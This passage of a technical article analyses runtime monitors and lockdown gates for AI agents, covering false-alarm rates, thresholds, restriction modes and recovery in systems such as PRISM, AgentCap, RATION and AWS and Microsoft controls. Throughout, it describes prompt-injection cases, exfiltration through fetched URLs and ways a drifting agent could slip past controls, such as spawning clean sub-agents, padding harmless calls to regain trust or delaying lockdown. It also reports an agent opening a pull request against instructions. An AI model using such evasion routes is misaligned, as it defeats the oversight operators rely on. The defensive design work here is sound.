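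One genuine case in three is much better than 21 in 610, but the first figure is for people and the second is for sessions. Three cases are also too few for a reliable rate. Snowflake also reports that it processes about 18,000 runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, which still leaves up to 36 a day for someone to review. Even a low false-alarm rate can therefore create steady work.

### False alarms in long sessions

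A false-alarm rate needs a unit, because a rate that is negligible for each call can be high for a session. If an honest call has a probability q of causing a false alarm, and calls are independent, the chance of at least one in a session of n calls is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

At q = 0.1%, it grows as follows.

| Calls in the session | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 47 (the example session) | 4.6% |
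| 100 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

To keep the chance of any false alarm at 3% over 500 calls, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.006% per call. Honest errors often come in clusters, so more of the false alarms would fall in the same sessions and more sessions would have none. Even so, a threshold that works in tests of eight or ten calls may interrupt a large share of jobs that run all day.

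RATION partly avoids this problem because its quantities only go up. If the final number of tool calls is within the limit, the count was within it throughout the run, so a percentile of final totals covers every check during the run. If a score can recover, an operator who wants 5% of honest sessions to trip the threshold should set it from the worst score in each past session, not from typical or final scores.

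Checking a number repeatedly and stopping when it looks significant can inflate the rate of false discoveries, as *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains for a computer-vision monitor. Statisticians call this the problem of repeated testing.

*E-valuator* (2025), by Sadhuka and colleagues, describes a test that controls the false-alarm rate over an agent's whole run. After each step, a separate model scores the run so far. The test then compares how likely this series of scores is in runs that fail, p₀, with how likely it is in runs that succeed, p₁:

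M = p₀(scores so far) / p₁(scores so far).

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when its running score, M, exceeds 1/α, where α is the share of successful runs in which the operator will accept a false alarm. For α = 3%, the threshold is 33.3. In successful runs, M starts at 1 and on average neither rises nor falls, so it seldom gets very high. Ville's inequality guarantees that at most a share α of successful runs ever reach the threshold, however many steps they take. The paper also describes a less cautious threshold that catches more failures but gives a weaker guarantee.

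The guarantee requires accurate estimates of both probabilities, so the operator needs enough recorded failures as well as successes. The guarantee can also make a test slow to detect a late change. In the example session, with the refusal rates assumed earlier for the CUSUM test, the logarithm of M would be −14.8 after the 44 permitted calls. The three refusals would raise it to −6.7, far below the 3.5 needed for an alarm. CUSUM can react to those refusals because its score cannot fall below 0, but it will also raise a false alarm in any honest session that runs long enough. E-valuator could learn that failures often begin late if its past runs include such failures.

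### Weighing a false restriction against the harm

Du and colleagues suggest that operators choose a percentile, such as the 95th or 99th, according to how often they are willing to interrupt users. With three limits each set at the 99th percentile, between 1% and 3% of honest runs would trip at least one. A simple calculation from decision theory can turn an operator's preference about interruptions into a threshold.

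Let p be the probability that the agent has drifted, C the cost of restricting an honest agent, and H the harm that the restriction prevents if the agent has drifted. Restricting the agent has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pH. Restriction is the better choice when pH > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + H).

Suppose the gate can either require the user's approval for outgoing messages or stop the session. Requiring approval costs an honest user $2 in time and prevents $250 of harm on average if the agent has drifted. Stopping the session costs $100 in lost work and prevents $500. The operator chooses between them by comparing the extra cost of stopping, $98, with the extra harm it prevents, $250.

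| Decision | Calculation | Worthwhile when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval rather than do nothing | 2 / (2 + 250) | 0.8% |
| Stop rather than require approval | 98 / (98 + 250) | 28% |

In the base-rate example, 94% of alarms are false. The remaining 6% chance of drift is enough to justify asking for approval but not stopping the session, so the monitor can still be useful if its alarms trigger only mild responses.

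Mild restrictions should have lower thresholds when they cost much less than severe ones but still prevent a good part of the harm. But if users approved nearly every message without reading it, requiring approval might prevent only $10 of harm, and its threshold would rise to 17%. Frequent false alarms make this more likely because users get into the habit of approving without reading.

The rule needs a probability of drift, which a trust score doesn't give. An AgentCap score of 0.3 does not mean there is a 70% chance that the agent has drifted. Likelihood ratios are one way to get from a score to a probability. If two sessions in 1,000 drift, the odds of drift are 2 to 998 before the monitor has any evidence. With the costs above, to justify requiring approval, the evidence must be about four times as likely with a drifting agent as with an honest one. To justify stopping the session, it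 must be about 196 times as likely.

In the CUSUM illustration, a refusal was 15 times as likely from a drifting agent as from a normal one. Leaving aside the permitted calls, one refusal would justify asking for approval, and two independent refusals would justify stopping, because their combined ratio is 225. But a second refusal caused by an automatic retry adds almost no evidence, so a gate should identify retries before multiplying the ratios.

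If the possible harm is very large, C/(C + H) is close to 0 and the gate should ask for approval almost regardless of the score. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes similar guidance from security specialists at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend sending high-impact actions to a person whatever the confidence score, and letting low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. AWS's *Agentic security*, a summary by one of the contributors to that guidance, recommends immediate containment for some behaviour and human judgement for the rest.

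### Collecting baseline data

An e-book from the SANS Institute recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. Help Net Security points out that those agents are running throughout that period with untuned rules. Baselines from human users are a poor substitute because a coding agent that starts many processes at once can look abnormal to a detector built for people, even when the agent and the detector are both working properly.

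Thirty days of data is a sensible minimum, but a threshold depends on the number of comparable runs. An agent that repairs tests twice a day produces 60 runs in a month. The 95th percentile is then the 57th-lowest value, and a normal new run has a 6.6% chance of exceeding it. An agent that prepares one monthly report produces only one run, and its next run has about a 50% chance of exceeding a limit set from the first. A month may also miss work that happens only at the end of a quarter or during an outage.

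The baseline can also include runs that drifted. Two bad runs in 1,000 barely move the 95th percentile, even if they are the longest of all. Categories with fewer than 20 past runs are especially vulnerable because their limits depend on the highest value, which can come from one bad run. Someone should inspect the longest runs in these categories before using them to set limits.

Agents and their work change, so a baseline becomes outdated. AWS recommends baselines that adapt as agents evolve. Adaptive baselines avoid a growing number of false alarms after a model update, but they can also hide slow drift if they adjust automatically. If each run is slightly more intrusive than the last and none triggers an alarm, the limits rise along with the behaviour. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping an old reference set and requiring a person to approve large changes in the limits.

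### New kinds of task

A new kind of task has no past runs, so RATION puts it in a fallback category. This category permits every available tool and, for each of the three quantities, uses the highest limit from any other category. This reduces false alarms but gives the least familiar tasks the loosest limits. A planted instruction cannot choose the category directly, because RATION classifies the task from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material. However, if the classifying model gives an invalid answer twice, RATION uses the fallback category and doesn't extract the explicit limits in the user's request, so a technical fault can weaken both kinds of limit.

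An operator can instead generate practice runs. Du and colleagues had a model invent user requests, ran the agent on them and built RATION's policies from the results. The attack success rate changed by less than one percentage point on all four benchmarks, but the effect on the task success rate varied. Without an attack, that rate fell from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn and from 80.0% to 48.3% on ASB, a benchmark with ten professional roles.

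Tool restrictions, rather than the limits on calls and tokens, may be the main cause of those losses. The practice runs also determined which tools each category permitted, and RATION blocks any tool outside that list. If the invented requests never needed a certain tool, an honest agent could lose access to it altogether. It is probably safer to use practice runs to set provisional limits than to ban tools outright.

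While the probability of drift is poorly known, the cost rule suggests that the operator start cautiously, by logging unusual counts without acting on them and requiring approval only for actions that could do serious harm. Fixed rules about tools and targets don't need a baseline, so they can protect the most sensitive files as soon as the first run begins.

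## What lockdown modes take away

When a score crosses its threshold, the gate has to choose which permissions to withdraw. At the end of the example session, the agent has read 40 files and tried three times to open the cloud credentials, but it has not edited anything. An honest agent would still need to change the function and rerun the test, while one that has drifted may be about to send out what it has read. The ideal restriction would allow the repair and keep the files' contents on the machine.

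### From a warning to the end of the session

The table lists the usual restrictions, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Restriction | What the agent can still do | Harm it stops | Work it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Everything | Harm the model avoids once warned | Almost none |
| Held call, with a request to reconsider | Everything, after an interruption | Actions the agent drops on a second look | Honest calls the agent drops too |
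| Slower calls | Everything, at a limited rate | Mass reading or deletion before anyone reacts | Large searches, urgent jobs |
| No dangerous tools | Read and edit with simpler tools | Scripts that collect, encrypt or delete files | Tests, builds, installations |
| Read-only access | Read, search, answer questions | Changes, deletions, payments | Any task that must change something |
| No network or new sub-agents | Read and edit local files | Sending data out, handing the job to another agent | Web research, downloads, parallel work |
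| Full isolation | At most, work on a copy cut off from real systems | New effects on real systems | Nearly all useful work |
| End of session | Nothing | Any further action by the agent | The whole task |

A warning is text that the gate adds to the model's prompt. PRISM, the security layer for OpenClaw, adds a notice telling the model not to obey instructions it finds in fetched content or tool results. This has almost no downside, and it may be enough when a model treats a planted comment as part of its task. It is less likely to help when an agent has misjudged the task itself. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, opened a pull request despite a clear instruction to post its results only to Slack.

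When a gate holds a call, it prompts the agent to reconsider instead of running the call. In an example by Du and colleagues, a user asks an agent to process a request for a price quote and email an acknowledgement to a named person. The quote request contains a planted instruction to email the quote to an outside auditor and add the auditor to the system. RATION blocks the email because the user named a different recipient. When the attack pushes the number of write or execute calls over the limit, RATION holds the next one. The agent then abandons the planted instruction and finishes the user's task.

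Security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute doubt that agents respond to warnings in this way. According to Help Net Security, they recommend suspending an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, because it will not stop to reconsider as a person would. The results for RATION partly contradict this, since adding the holds to its other controls reduced successful attacks on one of two benchmarks and made no difference on the other. Asking the agent to reconsider is worthwhile when the possible harm is small, but it is not a reliable way to prevent severe harm.

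A gate can also hold a call until a person approves it. It then relies on the person's attention instead of the agent's judgement. Microsoft's *securing ai* page summarises the company's Digital Defense Report 2026, which describes tests by Microsoft's own attack team. In some tests, approval prompts had no effect because they were ignored, and in others a false policy planted in the agent's long-term memory bypassed them.

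Slowing an agent down mainly gives a review more time to finish. If the gate allowed one call every ten seconds, the 40 reads in the example session would take six and a half minutes instead of one. ClawSentry's longest model review takes up to 30 seconds, so it could finish after three or four reads. But a delay barely hinders a thief who needs a single file, and it may make an agent that has to search hundreds of files for legitimate work too slow to be useful.

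The most dangerous tool is usually the shell, because it can run any command. Without it, the agent in the example could still edit the function but probably could not run the test. The operator could offer a narrower tool that runs only the project's tests, but an agent that can edit those tests could still use the tool to run any code.

Read-only access and loss of the network are hard to rank because they stop different things. Repairing a test normally requires writing to files and often needs no network, so cutting the network would hinder an honest agent in the example session much less than read-only access would. It would also do more to keep secrets on the machine. For an agent that researches prices on the web, losing the network would be the greater hindrance. Even when the gate cuts the network, it has to leave open the connection to the model, which usually runs on a remote server.

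Full isolation stops the agent from affecting real systems but keeps its files and working memory, which investigators may want to examine. Ending the session is simpler, but it can destroy that evidence along with any legitimate work the agent did. It may also leave things running. For example, a command the agent scheduled for midnight will still run unless someone removes it.

### How PRISM, AgentCap and RATION respond

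PRISM sets three rising thresholds on its session risk score. At the first, it adds a warning before the model receives its next prompt. At the second, it refuses calls to high-risk tools, and at the third, it refuses to create sub-agents. Li chose these stages because a single suspicious signal rarely justifies an outright refusal, while repeated signals should gradually reduce what the agent can do. PRISM can also block outgoing messages when its conversation score is too high.

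The order leaves a possible gap, because at some scores an agent has lost its high-risk tools but can still create a sub-agent. Unless the sub-agent inherits its parent's risk, it could start with a clean score and use the tools its parent has lost. An operator could close the gap by copying the parent's score to every new sub-agent or by blocking new sub-agents at the same threshold as high-risk tools.

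AgentCap revokes sensitive permissions when an agent's trust score falls below a first threshold. Below a second threshold, it revokes all permissions and sandboxes the agent. The sandbox is a status that the policy engine checks before issuing any new permission, so a sandboxed agent can no longer get a tool call approved. With the default settings, the agent loses write access after two anomalies in a row and all other permissions after three.

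This order does not suit the example session. Suppose the first threshold is 0.5. When the second refusal lowers trust to 0.427, the agent loses write access. It can no longer repair the function, but it can still search project files for secrets. It can do this until the third refusal. Suresh and Gao's policy language lets the operator specify which types of action to revoke at each threshold, so a different policy could restrict reading first.

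RATION's response depends on the type of rule. It always blocks a call to a tool outside the task category's permitted list, or a call that breaks an explicit limit in the user's request. These limits can name permitted values (send the report only to Alice), cap a single action (at most $200 per transfer) or cap a total (at most three emails). RATION reports the broken rule to the agent, which lets an honest agent try another way but also lets a drifting agent learn what to avoid.

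The limits taken from past runs are much less strict. If a call would exceed one, RATION holds the call and then raises that limit by half. With the limit of 38 tool calls from the earlier example, it would hold the 39th call and raise the limit to 57. The session has only 47 calls, so this limit would not interrupt it again, and an agent that kept trying could read the remaining files.

Each new limit is 1.5 times the last, so interruptions become rarer as the session goes on. An agent that ignored every request to reconsider could make 1,000 tool calls with only nine interruptions from this limit. Du and colleagues raise the limit so that RATION does not keep stopping an honest agent at the same level of activity. That is reasonable for a long, legitimate task, but it means the limits prompt the agent to reconsider without setting a firm cap on its total calls.

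The difference matters when a planted log entry makes an agent keep restarting a service. If the user set a maximum number of restarts, RATION would enforce it. Otherwise, it would hold back an occasional restart and then allow more as the limit rose. Operators who know that repetition is dangerous should set a hard limit themselves, since few users will think to mention one. Du and colleagues also suggest that, when a user is present, the system could ask them to confirm a call that violates the policy.

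### Matching the restriction to the signal

Restricting a suspicious agent to read-only access keeps it from damaging anything but doesn't prevent enumeration, which consists entirely of reading. The agent could still repeat all 40 reads from the example session and open any credentials that the fixed rules don't protect.

Even a read can send data out. A tool that fetches web pages usually counts as read-only because it changes nothing on the user's machine. But a web address can contain text, so an agent can put a password in an address on an attacker's server and then fetch the page. The server records the address, including the password, while the gate classes the fetch as a read.

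Microsoft's report describes s1ngularity, malware that hijacked AI command-line developer tools already installed on victims' machines to search for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. Removing the tools' ability to edit files would not have stopped them from searching for passwords.

A better response starts with the signal that triggered it.

| Signal | Restriction that fits | Restriction that largely misses |
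|---|---|---|
| Reads in folders unrelated to the task | Reading limited to the folders the task needs, approval for outgoing data | Read-only access |
| A planted instruction in a web page | No network or outgoing messages, no high-risk tools | Slower calls |
| Repeated attempts on a refused file | A block on that file through every tool | Loss of one reading tool |
| Writes during a reporting task | Read-only access | No network |
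| Rapid deletion or overwriting | Read-only access, and a halt to running commands | No new sub-agents |

A trust score alone isn't enough to make this choice. A score of 0.4 could result from two refused payments or from a long series of reads that the host labelled anomalous, and these require different restrictions. The gate therefore needs to keep the reasons for each drop along with the score. PRISM's list of risk entries could provide these reasons, although its three stages depend only on the total.

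If it is unclear which harm is likely, the gate can combine partial restrictions. In the example session, it could keep the agent inside the project folder, hide files such as .env and require approval for anything that leaves the machine. These restrictions would probably still let an honest agent finish the repair, but they would take away a drifting agent's most obvious way to exploit the files it had read. This takes more preparation than a single switch to read-only mode, because the operator has to know in advance which tools can send data.

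### Why a prompt cannot enforce a lockdown

Read-only mode is unreliable if it is imposed only by telling the model not to write any files, which is the simplest method. The model receives this instruction as text, alongside the planted text that may have caused the drift, and an attacker can add another instruction stating that the restriction has ended. Even without an attacker, the model may break the restriction to finish the task. The specialists from AWS and SANS write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" and conclude that the model should never serve as the control.

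A gate enforces a restriction by refusing to run the call. The model can still propose a write, but the proposal has no effect, whatever justification the model gives. In TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*, Nadim Abdo of Microsoft likewise argues for placing the controls outside the model, "where the model cannot bypass or tamper with them".

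The gate also has to control every route to the thing it protects. If it blocks the web-fetching tool but leaves the shell available, the agent can still download a page with a shell command. PRISM has this limit because it controls only the connections that pass through it. Li states that it is neither a complete sandbox nor a general firewall for other programs on the machine. PRISM also compares file paths as text, so a link with a harmless name may lead to a protected file.

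For these reasons, a strict lockdown needs help from the operating system or the network. A container, an isolated environment with its own view of files and connections, can cut off the network for every program the agent starts. The guidance from AWS and SANS recommends acting on four layers at once when an agent needs containment:

- revoke credentials and suspend sessions
- block outgoing connections
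- disable tools and freeze the current state
- restrict access to data and record more detail in the logs

The overlap is useful because one layer can stop what another misses. If the gate fails to recognise a shell command that sends data, a block on outgoing connections may still stop the data from leaving.

### Revoking permissions the agent already has

A gate that locks an agent down also has to handle the permissions it issued earlier. AgentCap issues them as signed tokens, which are records that name the agent, the session, the action and the expiry time. The signature proves that the policy engine issued the token. It stays valid after the token is revoked, so a tool that checked only the signature would still accept it.

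AgentCap avoids this because its gateway checks for revocation before forwarding each call, along with expiry, remaining uses and the agent's identity. The check took a median of 0.08 milliseconds in Suresh and Gao's tests, so there is little reason to skip it. Short lifetimes also limit the damage if something goes wrong. A 30-second payment permission soon becomes useless, while a day-long login could stay dangerous for the rest of the day.

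**Calls already running.** Revoking permissions only blocks new calls. If the agent has already started a script that copies a folder, the script can continue after the gate has withdrawn every permission. To stop it, the system has to find the script and any other processes it started. This is much easier if they all run in one container, because an operator can halt the whole container. Requests to outside services are harder to stop, since closing the connection to a bank, for example, doesn't necessarily cancel a transfer that the bank has already begun to process.

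If the agent has already read a password or API key, the gate cannot undo that. Anyone who has the credential can use it until the issuing service cancels it. Microsoft's report therefore recommends replacing exposed tokens and session credentials quickly. In the example session, the gate refused all three attempts on the credentials file, so those credentials are probably safe. But the 40 project files could have included other keys, so someone should check the list of reads before deciding that nothing needs to be replaced.

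It is better for the gate to store the key and add it to the agent's requests once they are approved, so that the agent never holds it. AgentCap's tokens are less useful to a thief than ordinary keys because each works only for one agent and session.

**Sub-agents.** An agent may have passed part of its authority to other agents before the lockdown. Under AgentCap, a supervisor can give a worker a permission that is no broader than its own and usually narrower. When the worker uses it, the gateway checks every step of the delegation back to the original permission and refuses the call if any of those permissions has been revoked. Revoking the supervisor's permission therefore blocks calls that depend on it, without the system having to find every worker. Checking a three-level chain took about 0.15 milliseconds.

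A worker can also hold permissions that the policy engine issued to it directly. Revoking the supervisor's permissions would not cancel them, even if the supervisor had passed the worker a planted instruction. A cautious operator would lower the trust scores of all agents that received messages from the suspect agent, or at least review their recent calls. If an agent has used the shell to start a separate agent program with its own login, the chain of permissions won't include that program.

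### Tasks left half done

A lockdown can cause harm by interrupting legitimate work partway through. Suppose an agent renames a column in a company's customer database and then has to update the application that uses the old name. If the gate imposes read-only mode between these steps, the application fails for every customer, even though the agent could have finished in a few seconds.

Similarly, an agent may send a payment request and lose its network access before the bank's confirmation arrives. The money may or may not have moved, so if a person or another agent repeats the request without checking, the company could pay twice.

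Programmers dealt with such interruptions long before agents, because computers and networks fail too. Databases offer transactions, which group changes so that either all take effect or none do. Payment services often accept a unique identifier with each request, so they can recognise a repeat and not pay twice. These methods also work for agents, but only if the tools use them. In the example above, a database transaction also doesn't cover the application code, which the agent changes separately.

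The gate could wait until the agent reaches a safe stopping point. This would protect the database change, but it would also give a drifting agent more time, and an attacker influencing the model could keep delaying the lockdown by making it report that one more step is needed. It would be safer to declare the critical steps before work begins, so that the gate can let the agent finish only those steps. If an action could itself cause serious harm, such as a large transfer, the gate should stop the agent at once, even if that leaves unfinished work to clean up.

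Cleaning up usually needs write access, which the lockdown may have removed. For example, restoring the old column name means writing to the database. It is better to leave cleanup to a person or a separate program with a fixed recovery procedure, because a drifting agent could present a harmful deletion as a repair. If some read access remains, the locked-down agent or whoever takes over can check whether a payment went through before anyone retries it.

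Backups and saved copies make recovery possible when prevention fails. AWS and SANS recommend keeping backups that nobody can alter, in storage the agent's credentials cannot reach. A perfect copy of the earlier state can restore a deleted file, but it can't undo some other actions, such as sending an email.

### AWS's tiers

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes how to build such a system from Amazon's cloud products. The system scores each agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions, then uses the score to assign it to one of four tiers.

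| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0 to 40 | Reading and listing, with only two tools visible |
| T2, supervised | 41 to 70 | Writing too, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71 to 90 | Executing and modifying, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91 to 100 | Full access, with review only afterwards |

The score is a weighted average of accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. Safety makes up only 20%, so an agent with perfect marks elsewhere and zero for safety would score 80 and count as trusted. AWS avoids this by setting a separate minimum for safety. If the safety score falls below that minimum, or the system detects a planted instruction, the agent immediately drops one or more tiers, whatever its average. Promotion is slower and depends on sustained performance.

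The gate enforces tiers with rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. Cedar rules either permit or forbid actions, and one matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. To demote an agent to probation, the system adds a rule that forbids writing, executing and deleting. This makes mistakes less likely than finding and editing every rule that allowed those actions. The system removes the prohibition when it promotes the agent.

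The gateway also leaves forbidden tools out of the list it gives the agent. AWS argues that an agent is unlikely to call a tool it has never seen. Hiding the tools may also prevent pointless refusals that would further lower an honest agent's score. This is less effective when an agent is demoted halfway through a session, because the tools are already in its context from an earlier list. The gateway therefore checks every call, whether or not the tool was listed.

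When one agent delegates an action to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies. A worker in T3 that acts for a supervisor in T1 gets only T1 permissions for that action. Without this rule, a demoted agent could regain its former permissions by delegating to a more trusted agent.

When safety falls, the system also restores the last version of the agent that passed AWS's release tests. This makes sense if a faulty change to the prompt or configuration caused the drift, but it does little against an instruction planted in a web page, since the restored version could read the same page.

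Operators can use an emergency stop that denies every tool call. AWS estimates that it takes effect "typically within seconds" but publishes no measurements. At the pace of the example session, a six-second delay would allow about four more file reads. That may be tolerable, but a payment takes only one call and could also go through in that time. AWS saves information about the state before each action to help operators recover from such mistakes.

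The post does not report how many attacks the tiers stop, how much work they interrupt or how often they demote an honest agent. It recommends its weights and tier boundaries as a starting template, so operators should treat them as suggestions to test. The lowest tier is mainly a read-only mode, which would reduce damage to files. Whether it prevented disclosure would depend on which two tools remained visible and what data they could reach.

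### Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions

Microsoft announced related controls on 19 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises*. One of them, Dynamic Permissions, narrows an agent's access even when the agent shows no sign of drift. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* explains that an agent starts without standing permissions and receives only the access its task requires, never more than its user has. These permissions can shrink as the task changes and expire when it ends.

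This would reverse the expand-only pattern that Wang, Li and Tian found in production systems. It would also make a later lockdown less important, because a drifting agent would have fewer permissions to misuse. But the agent could still misuse the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that needs permission to approve expenses could use it to approve false ones.

Two other controls respond to drift itself. Dynamic Agent Risk combines evidence about the agent's configuration, its behaviour and the resources it can reach, and updates its assessment as the agent works. Dynamic Conditional Access then changes what the agent may do. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* lists the available restrictions:

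- keep read access but block writes
- narrow the data and resources the agent can reach
- restrict network connections
- shorten or revoke temporary access
- require verified human approval
- isolate the agent's environment or stop it, at the highest levels of risk

The mode depends on the organisation's policy as well as the risk. This is more flexible than a fixed sequence, since an operator can cut network access for one kind of agent and block writes for another. In Microsoft's example, an agent that processes expenses encounters suspicious instructions and attempts an unrelated action. The system removes its permission to approve expenses but lets it continue to review them, which prevents a fraudulent approval. But if the agent had been instructed to leak employees' expense records, its continued access to those records would be a risk, and a network restriction would fit better.

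Microsoft gives each agent an identity separate from its user's, so an administrator can revoke the agent's access without locking out the user. Microsoft's Execution Containers, which became generally available in October, can also restrict an agent's access to files, applications and the network, so enforcement need not depend on one gate.

The system includes Guardian Agents, which are AI agents that investigate changes in risk and recommend or apply restrictions. People set the policies and keep control of consequential decisions. Automatic investigation could save a lot of time in a company with thousands of agents. But planted text can mislead a Guardian Agent just as it can mislead a judge model, so fixed rules should limit how far a Guardian Agent can relax a restriction.

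Help Net Security's account of the launch includes no measurements of attacks stopped, work lost or honest agents restricted. Microsoft says it already works with hundreds of thousands of agents, which shows experience at scale but not how well these controls perform. Its Digital Defense Report recommends that organisations measure revocation latency, the time needed to cut off a compromised agent, but the summary gives no such figure for Microsoft's own products. A useful test would also have to compare the full system with Dynamic Permissions alone, because narrow permissions could stop many attacks before the risk assessment changes.

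## How an agent gets out of lockdown

Some lockdowns are false alarms, and a justified one can outlast its cause, so a monitor needs a way to restore permissions. An agent can regain them by raising its score through good behaviour or by waiting until the evidence against it expires. Otherwise, a person has to release it. The right method depends mainly on how severe the restriction is and how much harm a mistaken release could do.

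### Which exit suits which restriction

An agent can leave lockdown through good behaviour only if it can still act. AgentCap's policy engine refuses every request from a sandboxed agent, so the agent can't produce the normal outcomes that would raise its score. Waiting doesn't help either, because the scoring formula doesn't include time. Suresh and Gao describe no procedure for ending the sandbox, so an operator has to provide one. That procedure also has to reset the score, because an agent released with its old score would still be below the sandbox threshold.

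Even when a restricted agent can act, its good behaviour may be weak evidence that it is honest. In the earlier CUSUM illustration, a gate refused 2% of an honest agent's calls and 30% of a drifting agent's, so about eight permitted calls offset the evidence of one refusal. If a lockdown limits the agent to reading project files, a drifting agent that keeps to those files looks much like an honest one, and its refusal rate might fall to 3%. It would then take about 264 permitted calls to offset the same refusal.

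Expiry doesn't require the agent to do anything, so it could end even full isolation. But a planted instruction can stay in the agent's context after the evidence of it has expired. Expiry is therefore best for mild restrictions, where a mistaken release would do little harm.

| Restriction | Suitable exit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or slower calls | Expiry | A mistaken release does little harm |
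| Approval for outgoing messages | Good behaviour over a minimum period | The agent still makes calls, and a person checks the riskiest ones |
| No write access or dangerous tools | A person's approval, or expiry if the evidence was weak | Calls made under the restriction reveal little |
| Full isolation | A person's approval | The agent makes no calls to judge |

If score entries expire after a fixed time, the length of a lockdown depends on how far apart the suspicious events were. Suppose the threshold is 50 points and each entry lasts ten minutes. An agent that collects 30 points at the start and another 30 at minute six enters lockdown at minute six and leaves at minute ten. If both events had happened at the same time, the lockdown would have lasted the full ten minutes. Operators should allow for this when they set the entry lifetime in Li's PRISM.

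Because PRISM clears the session score when a session ends, a user can also end a lockdown by starting a new session. This is reasonable if the suspicious text was only in the old conversation. If it was in a project file, the new agent may read that file and drift in the same way.

### How one false anomaly can isolate an agent

Under AgentCap's default settings and sample banking policy, it can be hard for an agent to recover through good behaviour. The policy allows a payment only if the agent's trust score is at least 0.8, which is also the starting score. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill. The agent checks the balance correctly, but the software hosting it wrongly labels the check as anomalous. The agent then tries twice to make the payment.

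| Event | Trust | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | Payments allowed |
| False anomaly | 0.560 | Payments no longer allowed |
| First payment attempt | 0.392 | Refused because trust is too low |
| Second payment attempt | 0.274 | Refused, and the agent enters the sandbox |

This result is calculated from Suresh and Gao's published rules; they don't report it themselves. Unlike the agent in the earlier example of an unpaid bill, which made a real mistake, this agent does nothing wrong, but the refusals still put it in the sandbox.

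If the agent doesn't retry, it still needs the 79 normal calls calculated earlier before it can make the payment. Paying a bill takes only a few calls, so an honest agent would probably run out of useful work long before then. A drifting agent could repeat harmless calls and reach 79 in about two minutes, at the rate of the 40 reads in the example session.

Changing the recovery rate doesn't solve this problem. The agent needs 16 normal outcomes at 0.05, the fastest rate Suresh and Gao tested, and 158 at 0.005, the slowest. A faster rate helps the honest agent finish its task but also makes it easier for a drifting agent to regain trust.

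The simplest fix is to stop counting refusals against the agent when low trust is the only cause. Both payment attempts would then leave the score at 0.56, and the agent would stay out of the sandbox. This exemption should be fairly safe if AgentCap runs its checks in the order that Suresh and Gao list them. In that order, a request reaches the trust check only after passing the checks on its declared purpose and on where its sensitive values came from. A payment to a recipient named only in untrusted text would fail before the trust check and still count against the agent.

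AgentCap already returns the reason for a refusal, and the gate could also use that message to tell the agent that retrying won't help and that it should ask the user. But the model may ignore this advice, and the software around it may retry automatically, so the exemption is more dependable. The message should leave out the exact score, because a drifting agent could use it to work out how many harmless calls it needs to get out of lockdown.

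Neither repair gets the bill paid. The operator could fix that by lowering the trust required for payments to 0.56 or less, which would let an agent at the starting score keep its access after one anomaly. The operator could also let a person approve this one payment, without weakening the rule for other payments.

### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

If a single threshold controls lockdown, a score that hovers around it can switch lockdown on and off every few calls. This repeatedly interrupts honest agents and gives drifting agents short periods with full permissions. To prevent this, a monitor can require a better score to leave lockdown than the score that triggered it.

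*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that does this for the tools AI agents use to manage mobile phone networks. It scores each tool from 0 to 100 and doesn't score the agents, but similar rules could govern an agent's permissions. The table shows the main states and their default rules.

| State | Permitted use | Moves down when | Moves up when |
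|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Everything | Score is below 70 | Already at the top |
| Monitored | Everything, with closer observation | Score is below 50, after at least 24 hours in this state | Score is at least 80, after 14 days without an anomaly |
| Restricted | Reading only | Score is below 20, after at least 4 hours in this state | Score is at least 70 and an operator approves |
| Revoked | Nothing | An operator confirms permanent removal | An operator approves, after someone has dealt with the cause |

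Suppose a trusted tool's score goes from 72 to 69, 71, 68 and then 74. With a single threshold of 70, the tool would change state four times. Under the rules in the table, it becomes monitored at 69 and stays monitored because its score never reaches 80.

The gap between the thresholds should be larger than the usual effect of one suspicious event. In an example by Sharma and colleagues, a faulty update makes a tool's recommendations drift, which lowers its trust score by 18 points. A tool that had just returned to the trusted state with a score of 80 would drop to 62 after such an event and need another 14 clean days. Sharma and colleagues say neighbouring thresholds are at least 20 points apart, but their defaults of 80 and 70 are only 10 apart.

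The same reasoning gives a minimum release score of 0.43 for AgentCap. An anomaly cuts trust by 30%, so an agent released with a lower score would go back to the sandbox after one more anomaly.

### Waiting periods

Sharma and colleagues also limit how fast a tool can lose its permissions. It moves down one state at a time, even if its score falls from 80 to 20 at once. If the score recovers during the 24-hour grace period, the system cancels the pending restriction, so a brief disturbance during planned maintenance doesn't remove a tool's write access. The grace period and the four hours in the restricted state mean that at least 28 hours pass between a tool's first downgrade and the loss of all its permissions, unless an operator changes the policy.

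That gives network staff time to investigate, but a drifting agent could do a lot of damage in the meantime. In the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, agents call each tool twice a minute, so a monitored tool could receive 2,880 calls in 24 hours while it still had write access. At 40 reads a minute, the agent in the example session could read 57,600 files in that time. The simulation's measures include how quickly other companies learn of a downgrade and how many services it affects, but not whether 24 hours is a suitable wait.

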